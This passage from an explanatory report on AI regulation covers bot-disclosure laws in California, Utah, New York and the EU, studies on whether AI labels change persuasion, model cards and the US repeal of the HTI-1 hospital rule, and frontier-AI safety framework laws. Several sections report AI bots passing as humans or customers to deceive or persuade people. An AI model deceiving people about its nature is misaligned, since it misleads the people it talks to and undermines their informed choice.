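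An automated account that poses as a customer and lies about losing weight on a diet pill meets every condition. If it poses as a customer but describes the pill accurately, a prosecutor would struggle to show any deception about content. If it poses as a widower who only wants to talk, the law does not apply because no sale or vote is involved. A person who uses a bot and clearly and conspicuously discloses it is not liable. The label is therefore a defence against a charge of deception, and most bots have no duty to carry one.

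The ban covers deceptive bots on sites of any size, from a tiny forum to Facebook. The law defines an "online platform" as one with at least 10 million monthly visitors in the United States, but that term appears only in a clause exempting service providers such as web hosts. The threshold is probably left over from an earlier draft, which would have required large platforms to take user reports of suspected bots and then label or remove the accounts. Legislators dropped that requirement after the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that platforms would label or delete human accounts by mistake.

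SB 1001 names no enforcer and sets no penalty. Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that the law gives private citizens no right to sue, although regulators and plaintiffs might try to bring claims under the state's unfair competition law. Ordinary users can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property.

Assembly Bill 410 of 2025 would have fixed much of this. It would have required any autonomous bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human to say at first contact that it was a bot, whatever its purpose, and to answer truthfully when asked. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added civil penalties and named the officials who could seek them, from the attorney general to city prosecutors. The Assembly passed the bill in June 2025, but Legiplex's *California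 Assembly Bill AB410* (2025) lists no action after the following month. In May 2026 the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* still had the 2018 wording.

### The European duty and its "obvious" exception

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty applies regardless of intent and is not limited to sales or votes. It binds the company that supplies the bot, whereas California's SB 1001 binds whoever uses it.

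The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 apply this rule to chatbots, voice assistants, bots on social networks and AI agents that write to people or negotiate for someone. A simple out-of-office reply is not an AI system and falls outside the rule. So does a tool that suggests wording to a call-centre worker, as long as the worker properly reviews the reply and sends it.

Providers do not have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if that is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a test that comes from EU consumer law. The Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases that leave almost no doubt. It reasons that people may know chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one, and that recognising them is getting harder as AI writes more like a human. A provider cannot rely on the exception if the general public, including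 children or people who know little about AI, can use the system and would find its nature less obvious.

In practice, the exemption covers mainly specialist tools and a few obvious cases. A coding assistant open only to professional developers needs no notice, and neither does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game if every player can tell what it is. A helpdesk chatbot does need one, as does a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal.

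One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions or calling the system an "assistant" is not. The Commission expects repeated reminders where the risks are higher, as with companion chatbots, financial or health advice, and users in distress. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

### Utah and the companion chatbots

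Utah passed a broader disclosure law and then cut it back. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 required businesses to tell customers, if asked, that they were dealing with generative AI. Members of licensed professions, such as doctors, had to disclose it at the start.

Utah's Senate Bill 226 of 2025 narrowed both duties. A business now has to disclose its use of AI only when a customer clearly and unambiguously asks, and a licensed professional only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving health data or advice on significant personal decisions. The amendment also protects businesses from penalties for failing to disclose if their systems identify themselves as AI at the start of an interaction and throughout it. The state's consumer protection agency can fine violators up to $2,500 per violation. The amendment spares firms from labelling trivial exchanges, but customers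 often have to suspect they are dealing with a machine before they think to ask.

California took the opposite course for companion chatbots, which keep up a humanlike relationship with a user. Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires the operator to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. When the operator knows the user is a minor, the chatbot must by default repeat the notice and suggest a break at least every three hours. Operators must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires reminders at least every three hours for users of all ages.

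The reminders are new. A label on a Wikipedia or Telegram account stays in view, but a notice at the top of a long chat scrolls away. The reminders also address a different danger, that a teenager may come to depend on a companion despite knowing it is software.

### Who enforces the label

SB 1001 has produced no well-known prosecution. Almost six years after the law took effect, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued for stronger enforcement without citing a case under it. SB 243 may be enforced more often, because people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. In the EU, national authorities have been able to act on Article 50(1) only since August 2026.

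Enforcement is difficult partly because of how much a Californian prosecutor has to prove. The prosecutor must find the person behind the account, then prove that person's intent, the deception and its commercial or electoral purpose. A Wikipedia administrator can block a bot simply for running without approval. Volunteers there flagged TomWikiAssist and blocked it within days.

### What the laws left out

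None of these laws requires a bot to be useful, harmless or wanted, which is the first thing a Wikipedia operator has to show. A labelled bot that fills a forum with worthless posts complies with SB 1001. The label does not have to identify who runs the bot, so someone who reads "automated account" still does not know where to complain. The people who put up with the bot get no say in whether it stays, though the 2018 draft would have let them report it.

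The European Commission has restored operator disclosure for AI agents, expecting an agent to disclose both that it is AI and on whose behalf it acts. It suggests using electronic credentials, such as those in the EU's planned digital identity wallets, to make the claim verifiable. But Article 50(1) requires only that people be informed they are interacting with an AI system, so a court could find that the Commission has added a duty the legislators did not write.

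Defenders of the thinner laws can reply that Wikipedia's other rules would not work on the whole internet. Wikipedia's volunteers can judge whether a bot is useful because they share one project, and they can see and reverse every edit. Users of the open web have no such common purpose. Volunteers could not test each of Telegram's 10 million bots, and Reddit already removes about 100,000 accounts a day. Requiring a government office to approve bots before they could post would amount to licensing speech, which American courts almost never allow.

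This argument is convincing about approval but weaker about the operator, since X already links automated accounts to human-run ones and California's telephone rule requires callers to name the business. It is partly convincing about removal. Platforms delete bots at scale, but they decide for themselves, and their users have much less say than Wikipedia's editors do.

### The free speech objection

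Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo's *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) gave the fullest early account of why even a label could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. They accept that a label seems harmless at first, because it neither censors a message nor names its author. They worry most about enforcement. If officials suspect an account of being an undisclosed bot, its owner may have to prove that a human is posting, which could unmask an anonymous critic of the government. Lamo and Calo also argue that labelling laws fit their stated aims poorly and could help private companies or other governments to censor. Some bots are satire or art, and a compulsory label could spoil the work.

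The EFF made a related objection to AB 410 in 2025, arguing that a duty to label every bot, including harmless ones, serves no significant public interest, and that humans write the bots' code and often their answers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that older chatbots repeated their programmers' words, but generative AI produces sentences nobody wrote or predicted. It cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that technology may weaken the link between an AI system's decisions and a human's right to speak. The committee added that AB 410 let bots discuss anything once they had disclosed that they were bots, and that courts usually judge disclosure rules more leniently than bans.

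The committee conceded that a bot closely tuned to one person's views might still carry that person's protected speech. Its reply also does little to answer Lamo and Calo's point about anonymity, which concerns people whom officials mistake for bots. Reddit faces the same problem when it asks suspicious accounts to prove that a person is behind them. Reddit says it prefers outside verification tools that do not reveal a user's identity to the company, but a state would still have to persuade people to trust such a tool.

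Free speech concerns help explain why SB 1001 is so narrow. A law limited to deliberate deception about a sale or a vote is easier to defend in court than a general duty to label bots, but it covers few bots and is hard to enforce even against those.

### Whether labels change what people do

Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong, Zheng Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, tested disclosure in a financial services company's sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. They randomly assigned customers to human callers or a voice chatbot, and varied whether and when the chatbot disclosed that it was a bot. Without disclosure, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.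 The chatbot followed a script and predates today's models, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the result shows why a seller might want to hide a bot, and why a voluntary norm of disclosure may not hold in sales.

The result was different for political messages. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos, Chen Shani, Weiyan Shi and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. About 95% of participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

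Conversations seem to work the same way. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), Esther Boissin, Thomas Costello, Daniel Spinoza-Martín and colleagues had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly founded belief with an AI model. The model weakened the belief about equally whether the researchers presented it as an AI or as a human expert.

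These experiments count against the idea that a label protects voters from persuasion, which was one of the two purposes of SB 1001. They do not show that labels are useless, because the participants had agreed to take part in a study. On social media, someone who sees the label can scroll past or block the account, much as many of Luo's customers cut their calls short. The Zurich experiment on Reddit does not test this, since none of its accounts carried a label.

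Disclosing the use of AI can also reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which people such as professors, analysts and managers admitted using AI in their work. Others trusted them less than those who kept quiet, even when disclosure was compulsory, but trusted people exposed by a third party least of all. If the same holds for bots, operators will disclose voluntarily only when they think they are likely to be caught. This supports a legal duty to disclose, but without enforcement operators would still have an incentive to hide.

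The three-hour reminders for companion chatbots have weaker support. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that many users already know what they are talking to, and that some confide in a chatbot because it is not a person. A repeated reminder might deepen the isolation of someone who is lonely or in distress. Their argument draws on earlier research, and they did not test the reminders themselves. California and New York adopted the reminders without a trial.

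## How did model cards become a legal requirement, and why did the United States drop one?

A model card should include how often a model is wrong and whether it fails some people more than others, while a bot label only identifies it as a machine. Researchers, most of them at Google, proposed in 2019 that anyone releasing a model should publish a card with it. Regulators in the United States and Europe later wrote their own versions. One of these, a US federal rule for hospital software, took effect in January 2025 and ends on 28 December 2026.

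### What the 2019 proposal asked for

Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu, Andrew Zaldivar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that anyone releasing a trained model attach a page or two of documentation under nine headings. These cover the model's basic details, its intended use, factors that might affect its performance (such as the age of the people it assesses), performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and remaining caveats.

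Mitchell and colleagues mainly asked makers to report results for each group separately, and for combinations such as older women. Suppose a hospital tool catches 90% of the cases of an illness in patients under 75 and 50% in older patients, and older patients account for one case in ten. The tool catches 86% of cases overall, which looks respectable even though it misses half of the cases in older patients. One of the team, Timnit Gebru, had found with Joy Buolamwini in 2018 that commercial software for guessing people's gender from photographs was wrong about up to about 35% of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

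The proposed cards were meant to let engineers compare models, companies check whether a model suited their purpose, and people affected by a model's decisions learn whether it tended to fail people like them. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, since the proposal gave nobody the job of checking.

Health care soon had its own version. Mark Sendak, Michael Gao, Nathan Brajer and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*, designed a one-page label for a tool that Duke University's hospital used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They wrote it for the doctors and nurses who would see the tool's warnings and included advice on when not to rely on them.

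### How developers filled in the cards

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, shows a card on each model's page and supplies a template. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 of these cards in *What's documented in AI?* About three-quarters described how the developers had trained the model. Only about one in six discussed limitations, a similar share reported an evaluation, and about 2% covered environmental impact. Mitchell and colleagues most wanted cards to give separate results for each group, but most of these cards cannot have done so, because those results belong in the evaluation section.

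The cards predate today's models, and many describe small projects that few people used. The pattern still makes sense, because developers know how they trained a model and can write it down in a few minutes, while an evaluation takes work and a list of limitations may put users off. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had thin cards or none, and downloads of those models rose moderately afterwards. Users may therefore want the information more than developers want to supply it.

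Large companies have more staff to write cards, and some of their cards run past a hundred pages, but the companies have not become steadily more open. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2025) scored companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had revised their questions and made the criteria tougher. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

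Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing its model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a card, saying the model was not a frontier model. Critics complained, but nobody could compel either company to follow the norm.

### A sepsis tool under four sets of rules

A typical sepsis tool reads vital signs and test results from a hospital's electronic records, calculates a risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of one such tool, made by the records company Epic, on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the probability that the tool ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The tool missed two-thirds of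 the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic later overhauled the tool.

The federal rule known as HTI-1 required vendors to tell hospitals where they had tested such a tool and on whom. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, issued the rule in January 2024 for electronic records software that seeks federal certification. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts the share of hospitals using certified software at more than 96%.

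HTI-1 expanded an older list of "source attributes", facts about a decision tool that its users could look up, to 31 for predictive tools. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the repeal, they covered the tool's developer and funding, intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and plans for monitoring. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, a guide from an association of health information professionals, links the attributes to "advanced structured model cards" and explains that they help an organisation judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. ONC itself came to call the attributes model cards.

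The attributes included measures of fairness, so HTI-1 kept much of the demand for results by group, but a vendor could mark some fields, including those on outside validation, as unavailable. The rule also covered only tools that the certified vendor supplied. C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) explains that it excluded other companies' tools even when they delivered their predictions through the certified software. The software's users could see the card but the public could not, although vendors did have to disclose how they managed risks, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) records.

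The EU would probably treat the sepsis tool as high-risk, because it is medical software that an outside body has to certify. Under the AI Act, the provider must then write technical documentation on the tool's design, data, testing and accuracy, and keep it for the authorities for ten years. The provider must also give the hospital instructions for use that describe, where appropriate, how well the tool works for the groups of people it will assess. These duties do not begin before December 2027.

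If the vendor built its tool on a general-purpose model, the company behind that model has also had documentation duties since August 2025. The voluntary code of practice for these models includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers the model's architecture and size, the origin of its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Each item on the form goes to companies that build on the model or, only on request, to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities. The form does not include test results by group, and companies that sign the code only have to consider publishing the information they record.

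California's SB 53 also deals with the underlying model. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report that includes, besides the model-card items, the types of output the model produces and a way to contact the company. The report must be out by the time the model is released, which rules out a three-week delay like Google's. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The catastrophic risks the law covers are incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a hospital would not learn from the report whether the model does worse with older patients.

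The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the United States, recommended model cards in draft guidance in January 2025 and included a sample. It suggested that makers report performance by patient group and use the card in the device's labelling and in the public summary of their application. FDA guidance does not bind makers. Nonalgorithmic also points out that many of the decision tools inside electronic records fall outside the FDA's device review.

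| Legal form | What it covers for the sepsis tool | Reader | Public? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | 31 attributes, including funder, training data, validation and fairness | Users of the certified software | No, apart from information on risk management | Loss of certification |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Design, data, testing, and accuracy for relevant groups | Authorities; hospitals get instructions for use | No | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
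| EU Model Documentation Form | Only the general-purpose model underneath, if there is one | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model | Only if the company chooses | The same fines for breaching the Act, none for departing from the form |
| SB 53 transparency report | Only the frontier model underneath, if there is one | Anyone | Yes, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
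| FDA draft guidance | Intended use, limits, and performance by patient group, if the tool is a medical device | FDA reviewers and users | Partly, through the public summary | None for ignoring the guidance, but the FDA can refuse to authorise the device |

Only the FDA's draft, which is not binding, combines results by group with some public access. Among the binding rules, the EU's and HTI-1 required results by group to go to authorities or customers, not the public. California required a public report but did not require those results in it.

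### Why ONC proposed the repeal

ONC proposed removing the cards on 29 December 2025, almost a year after they became compulsory. The proposal was part of HTI-5, a larger package the Trump administration meant to cut the cost of certification. ONC had cited President Biden's executive order on AI when it adopted HTI-1. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office and later ordered agencies to revisit what they had done under it. In the proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), ONC noted that it had first proposed the source attributes more than six months before Biden signed his order, but that the proposal shared many of the order's aims.

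ONC's main practical argument was that nobody seemed to read the cards. Software developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background. It had "no publicly available evidence" that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one attribute. It also knew of no hospital that had dropped a poor algorithm, or tested an algorithm on its own patients, because of a card. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals decide which tools to use.

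This is weak evidence for a strong conclusion. The reports about clinicians came from the Electronic Health Record (EHR) Association, whose members make the software and bore the cost of the cards. HTI-1 did not require anyone to count how often users opened a card, and a hospital that rejected a tool after reading one had no reason to announce it. The cards were not public, so researchers outside the hospitals could not easily study them. Whether hospitals were ignoring the cards or quietly using them, one would expect no published evidence after one year.

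ONC's second argument was about sepsis. When it issued HTI-1, it estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. By late 2025, it had found no research showing that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI, and it understood that the savings were not appearing. But the estimate depended on hospitals changing what they buy, and a hospital rarely replaces its records software, or the tools that come with it, within a year, so the missing savings are only weak evidence against the estimate.

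The developers had a better point about coverage. A records company had to write a card for its sepsis tool, while a start-up selling a rival tool outside the certification programme did not. The EHR Association had called this "simply unacceptable". ONC replied that it had tried to encourage consistent rules across the health department but lacked the legal power to treat similar products alike. A disclosure duty that falls on only some competitors can put those who disclose at a disadvantage, since buyers may see the weaknesses of their products but not those of their rivals' products.

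ONC also argued, again relying on the developers' claims, that the requirements were slowing innovation. It proposed dropping both the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

### What the final rule kept and what it cut

ONC's proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final rule of October 2026 removes 14 criteria, revises seven and keeps 39. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the agency put off its decisions on information blocking, the practice of obstructing access to health data. ONC also kept basic privacy and security requirements it had proposed to drop.

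The final rule dropped the model card requirement entirely. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), it removed the requirements to display source attributes and keep them up to date, along with the risk management requirements. The $1.55 billion in the title is the agency's estimate of savings from the whole rule, not from dropping the cards alone.

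ONC opens its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), by presenting the cuts as a way to lower barriers to entry and give hospitals more choice. Nonalgorithmic summarises the agency's final reasons for dropping the cards as follows: clinicians made little use of them during care, their costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms belongs to the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

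### Who reads a model card in a hospital

A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that the agency had considered the wrong readers. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert has to decide whether to examine the patient, and a description of the training data won't help much with that. The committee that decides whether to install the tool, the staff who negotiate the contract and the safety team that investigates when alerts go wrong do need that description. They might open the card only twice in five years, but those readings could matter more than a thousand by nurses.

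ONC itself had encouraged the idea that the card's readers were clinicians. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged them to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!" This focus on clinicians was closer to Duke's sepsis label than to the 2019 proposal, which also addressed organisations deciding whether to adopt a model. A year later, ONC treated clinicians' lack of interest as a reason to withdraw the card from everyone.

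There is some evidence that the cards had other readers. *ONC HTI-1*, part of an online guide for academic medical centres, includes the source attributes in the checklist a hospital should complete before it accepts a clinical AI tool, and reports that several major centres adopted the model card format because of the rule. The Minnesota Department of Health compared the card to a nutrition label that helps providers vet products. The LTPAC HIT Collaborative (2026), which represents long-term care providers, asked ONC to keep the cards for the governance and safety of algorithms. WEDI, a health data industry group, reported that physicians had found the decision support requirement valuable, which is also evidence against the agency's account of clinicians.

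Most of these are statements of support, and a hospital association that values model cards may never have used one. The checklist is better evidence because it gives someone a reason to open the card. But it comes from large academic centres with data scientists and governance committees, which small rural hospitals lack.

The most detailed objection came from the California Department of Justice (2026), in a letter signed by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In August 2022 the department had begun asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many replied that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors built their models, because the vendors treated the details as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this made the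 results fairer.

In the letter, Bonta answered the agency's arguments one by one. If some clinicians cannot use the cards, he wrote, ONC should revise them rather than abandon them. If other companies escape the requirement, the government should not settle for the "lowest common denominator". He also pointed out that the cards helped hospitals meet legal duties that remain after the repeal. Federal rules still require hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, but vendors no longer have to tell them what is in the tools.

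The last of these points is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on how many people read the cards in 2025. The hospital inquiry is weaker support than Bonta suggests, because it began more than two years before the cards became compulsory and so can't show that they gave hospitals the information they lacked. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents called AI transparency important. CHAI's members include health systems and technology companies, and few people in such a group would say otherwise.

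### Whether the norm or its legal form failed

The comments, the hospital inquiry and the academic checklist all point to organisations that want to know how vendors tested their tools and have trouble finding out. Nothing in the record suggests that hospitals stopped wanting this information, as they would have if the norm had failed. Most of the problems ONC complained about came from choices in the rule about which companies it covered, where the card appeared and whom the agency expected to read it.

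ONC could have fixed part of this with its existing powers. It could have dropped the duty to display the card to every clinician and required vendors to send it to the hospital before purchase and after each major update. It could have made the cards public, as the 2019 proposal envisaged, so that researchers could compare vendors' figures with results from real hospitals. The gap in coverage was harder to close, since ONC certifies records software and has no general authority over AI companies. Only Congress could have put every vendor under the same duty, though the FDA could have done so for tools that count as devices.

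But even a better rule would have been limited by the fact that vendors write the cards. Epic's figures for its sepsis tool looked good until outsiders tested it. A card could have usefully warned that the tool lacked outside validation, but it took a test on Michigan's own patients to show how badly the tool performed there.

Results by group can mislead too. Bonta's letter describes an algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it favoured white patients because it used past health spending to estimate need, and Black patients with the same illnesses had cost the system less. The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups, so a card that reported its accuracy by race, as Mitchell and colleagues recommended, could have looked fair. A reader might have noticed the problem in the description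 of what the algorithm predicted, but only if they questioned whether spending was the right thing to predict.

Nonalgorithmic draws a related lesson from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and clinician review raised that to 84%, so the reviewers reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. The public knows this because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued to obtain them. These records show what the tool did, while a model card describes what its maker expects it to do. HTI-1 required developers to manage risks after release, which might have produced more such records, but HTI-5 removes that duty along with the cards.

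### Whether voluntary cards will survive

Voluntary cards existed before HTI-1 and will outlast it in some places. According to Bonta's letter, CHAI had already put its own model cards to use in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, one of the largest in the country. Academic centres can keep the source attributes on their checklists. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write all 31 into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. A contract can also improve on the federal rule, because a hospital can demand a card from a start-up that ONC could not regulate, and can refuse to pay if the vendor leaves the validation fields blank.

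Under a voluntary scheme, whether a hospital gets a model card depends on its bargaining power. Kaiser can tell a vendor that it won't buy without one. A rural hospital that already uses a company's records software, and gets the sepsis tool as part of the package, has little leverage. The National Rural Health Association recalled in its comments that it had supported HTI-1 partly because the rule made algorithms more transparent. HTI-1 gave small hospitals the same 31 answers as large ones without any negotiation, and no voluntary scheme does that yet.

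Vendors have already written the cards, so many hospitals may notice no change on 28 December. Once a vendor retrains a model, however, it will have no duty to update the card, and a hospital could be relying on test results for a version it no longer runs. The Hugging Face cards suggest that vendors will neglect evaluations and limitations first. Developers there mostly left out those sections, which a hospital would need to judge a sepsis tool, but kept describing how they trained their models.

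## How did AI companies' own safety frameworks become law?

A safety framework is a developer's promise about its future models, whereas a model card describes an existing one. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow one. None of the laws specifies how strict the framework must be, and the companies can still rewrite it.

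### Threshold, test and response

Most frameworks follow the same pattern. The company names a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. It commits to running tests, usually called evaluations, to check whether a model has crossed the threshold. It also states what it will do if a model has, such as guarding the model more closely against theft, adding safeguards before release or halting training.

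*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise their safety frameworks, quotes an example from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic promised a full assessment whenever a model's results on automated tests in risky fields showed a fourfold gain in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements would also trigger an assessment. If a model needed the company's stricter security standard, Anthropic would not train anything equally or more capable until the standard was in place, and it would pause any training run that reached that level.

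A company can loosen any one of these parts without changing the others. It can raise the threshold, test less often, or change "we will pause" to "we may pause", and the document will still look like a safety framework.

### From company policy to shared pledge

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before governments and companies met at the AI summit in Seoul. Twenty companies, according to CSIS, signed the summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a pledge to withhold models that posed unacceptable risks.

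The signatories also promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Seven frameworks in Zhu's collection are dated that month: those of Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and a draft from xAI. That brought the number of developers with a framework to twelve. Before Seoul, publishing a framework was a voluntary practice at three companies. After it, a signatory that had no framework by the Paris summit had broken a public promise, and outsiders could hold that against it even though the promise was not enforceable in court.

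### What each legal text requires

Legislators who borrow this practice can require companies to have a framework, publish it, follow it, or meet a standard that someone else has set, with each requirement stricter than the last.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to holding companies to an outside standard. Companies that sign it must review their framework at least every twelve months and send each update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The code rests on the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the AI Office can ask whether a framework does enough as well as whether the company followed it. The code also covers risks that the American laws leave out, such as large-scale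 manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

California's SB 53, signed two months later, requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, but the framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten listed topics. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A framework stating that the company does not use outside evaluators could apparently still comply. The company must not mislead the public about whether it follows the framework, although a false statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from its internal use of its models.

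New York copied much of this word for word. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, repeats California's finding that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", as well as a passage on AI's benefits for wildfire forecasting. The laws differ in enforcement. New York asks companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics, and treats a company's failure to comply with its own framework as a violation. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules and add reporting duties without going back to the legislature. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

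Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act goes significantly further than its predecessors by requiring a yearly independent audit.

| Text | Publish a framework? | Follow it? | Outside standard | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
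| Company policies, from 2023 | Company's choice | No legal duty | None | Company's choice |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Pledged | Pledged | None | Not compulsory |
| EU code, 2025 | Signatories, possibly as a summary | Signatories | The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Yes, with redactions | Yes | None | None; company reports how far it used one |
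| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Yes, with redactions | Yes | None, though a regulator can add reporting rules | None; company reports how far it used one |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Yes, with redactions | Yes | None | Annual audit from 2028 |

### What fell away in drafting

The American laws grew out of a stronger bill, California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity and a means of full shutdown in place before they started training a model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would also have required annual outside audits and set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source models. They had a point, since a developer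 cannot switch off copies that other people have already downloaded.

Legislators then cut back SB 53 too. The Assembly committee lists the cuts and says they were meant to address opponents' concerns. Legislators removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and made assessments of internal risks confidential. They also replaced "safety and security protocols" with "frontier AI frameworks", using the companies' own word, "framework".

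New York gave up the most when it amended its law. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also required each company to have a protocol specifying protections that would reduce that risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed the following March replaced the original text with a version of California's law. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how a published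 framework replaced the protocol.

Hochul's objection was partly fair, because nobody can say exactly when a risk from a new model becomes unreasonable. But courts decide what is reasonable all the time, as Judge Hand did for the tugs without radios. The legislature could also have defined the standard more closely, but dropped it instead. The final act preserves existing remedies, so an injured person could still sue for negligence and use the company's framework as evidence.

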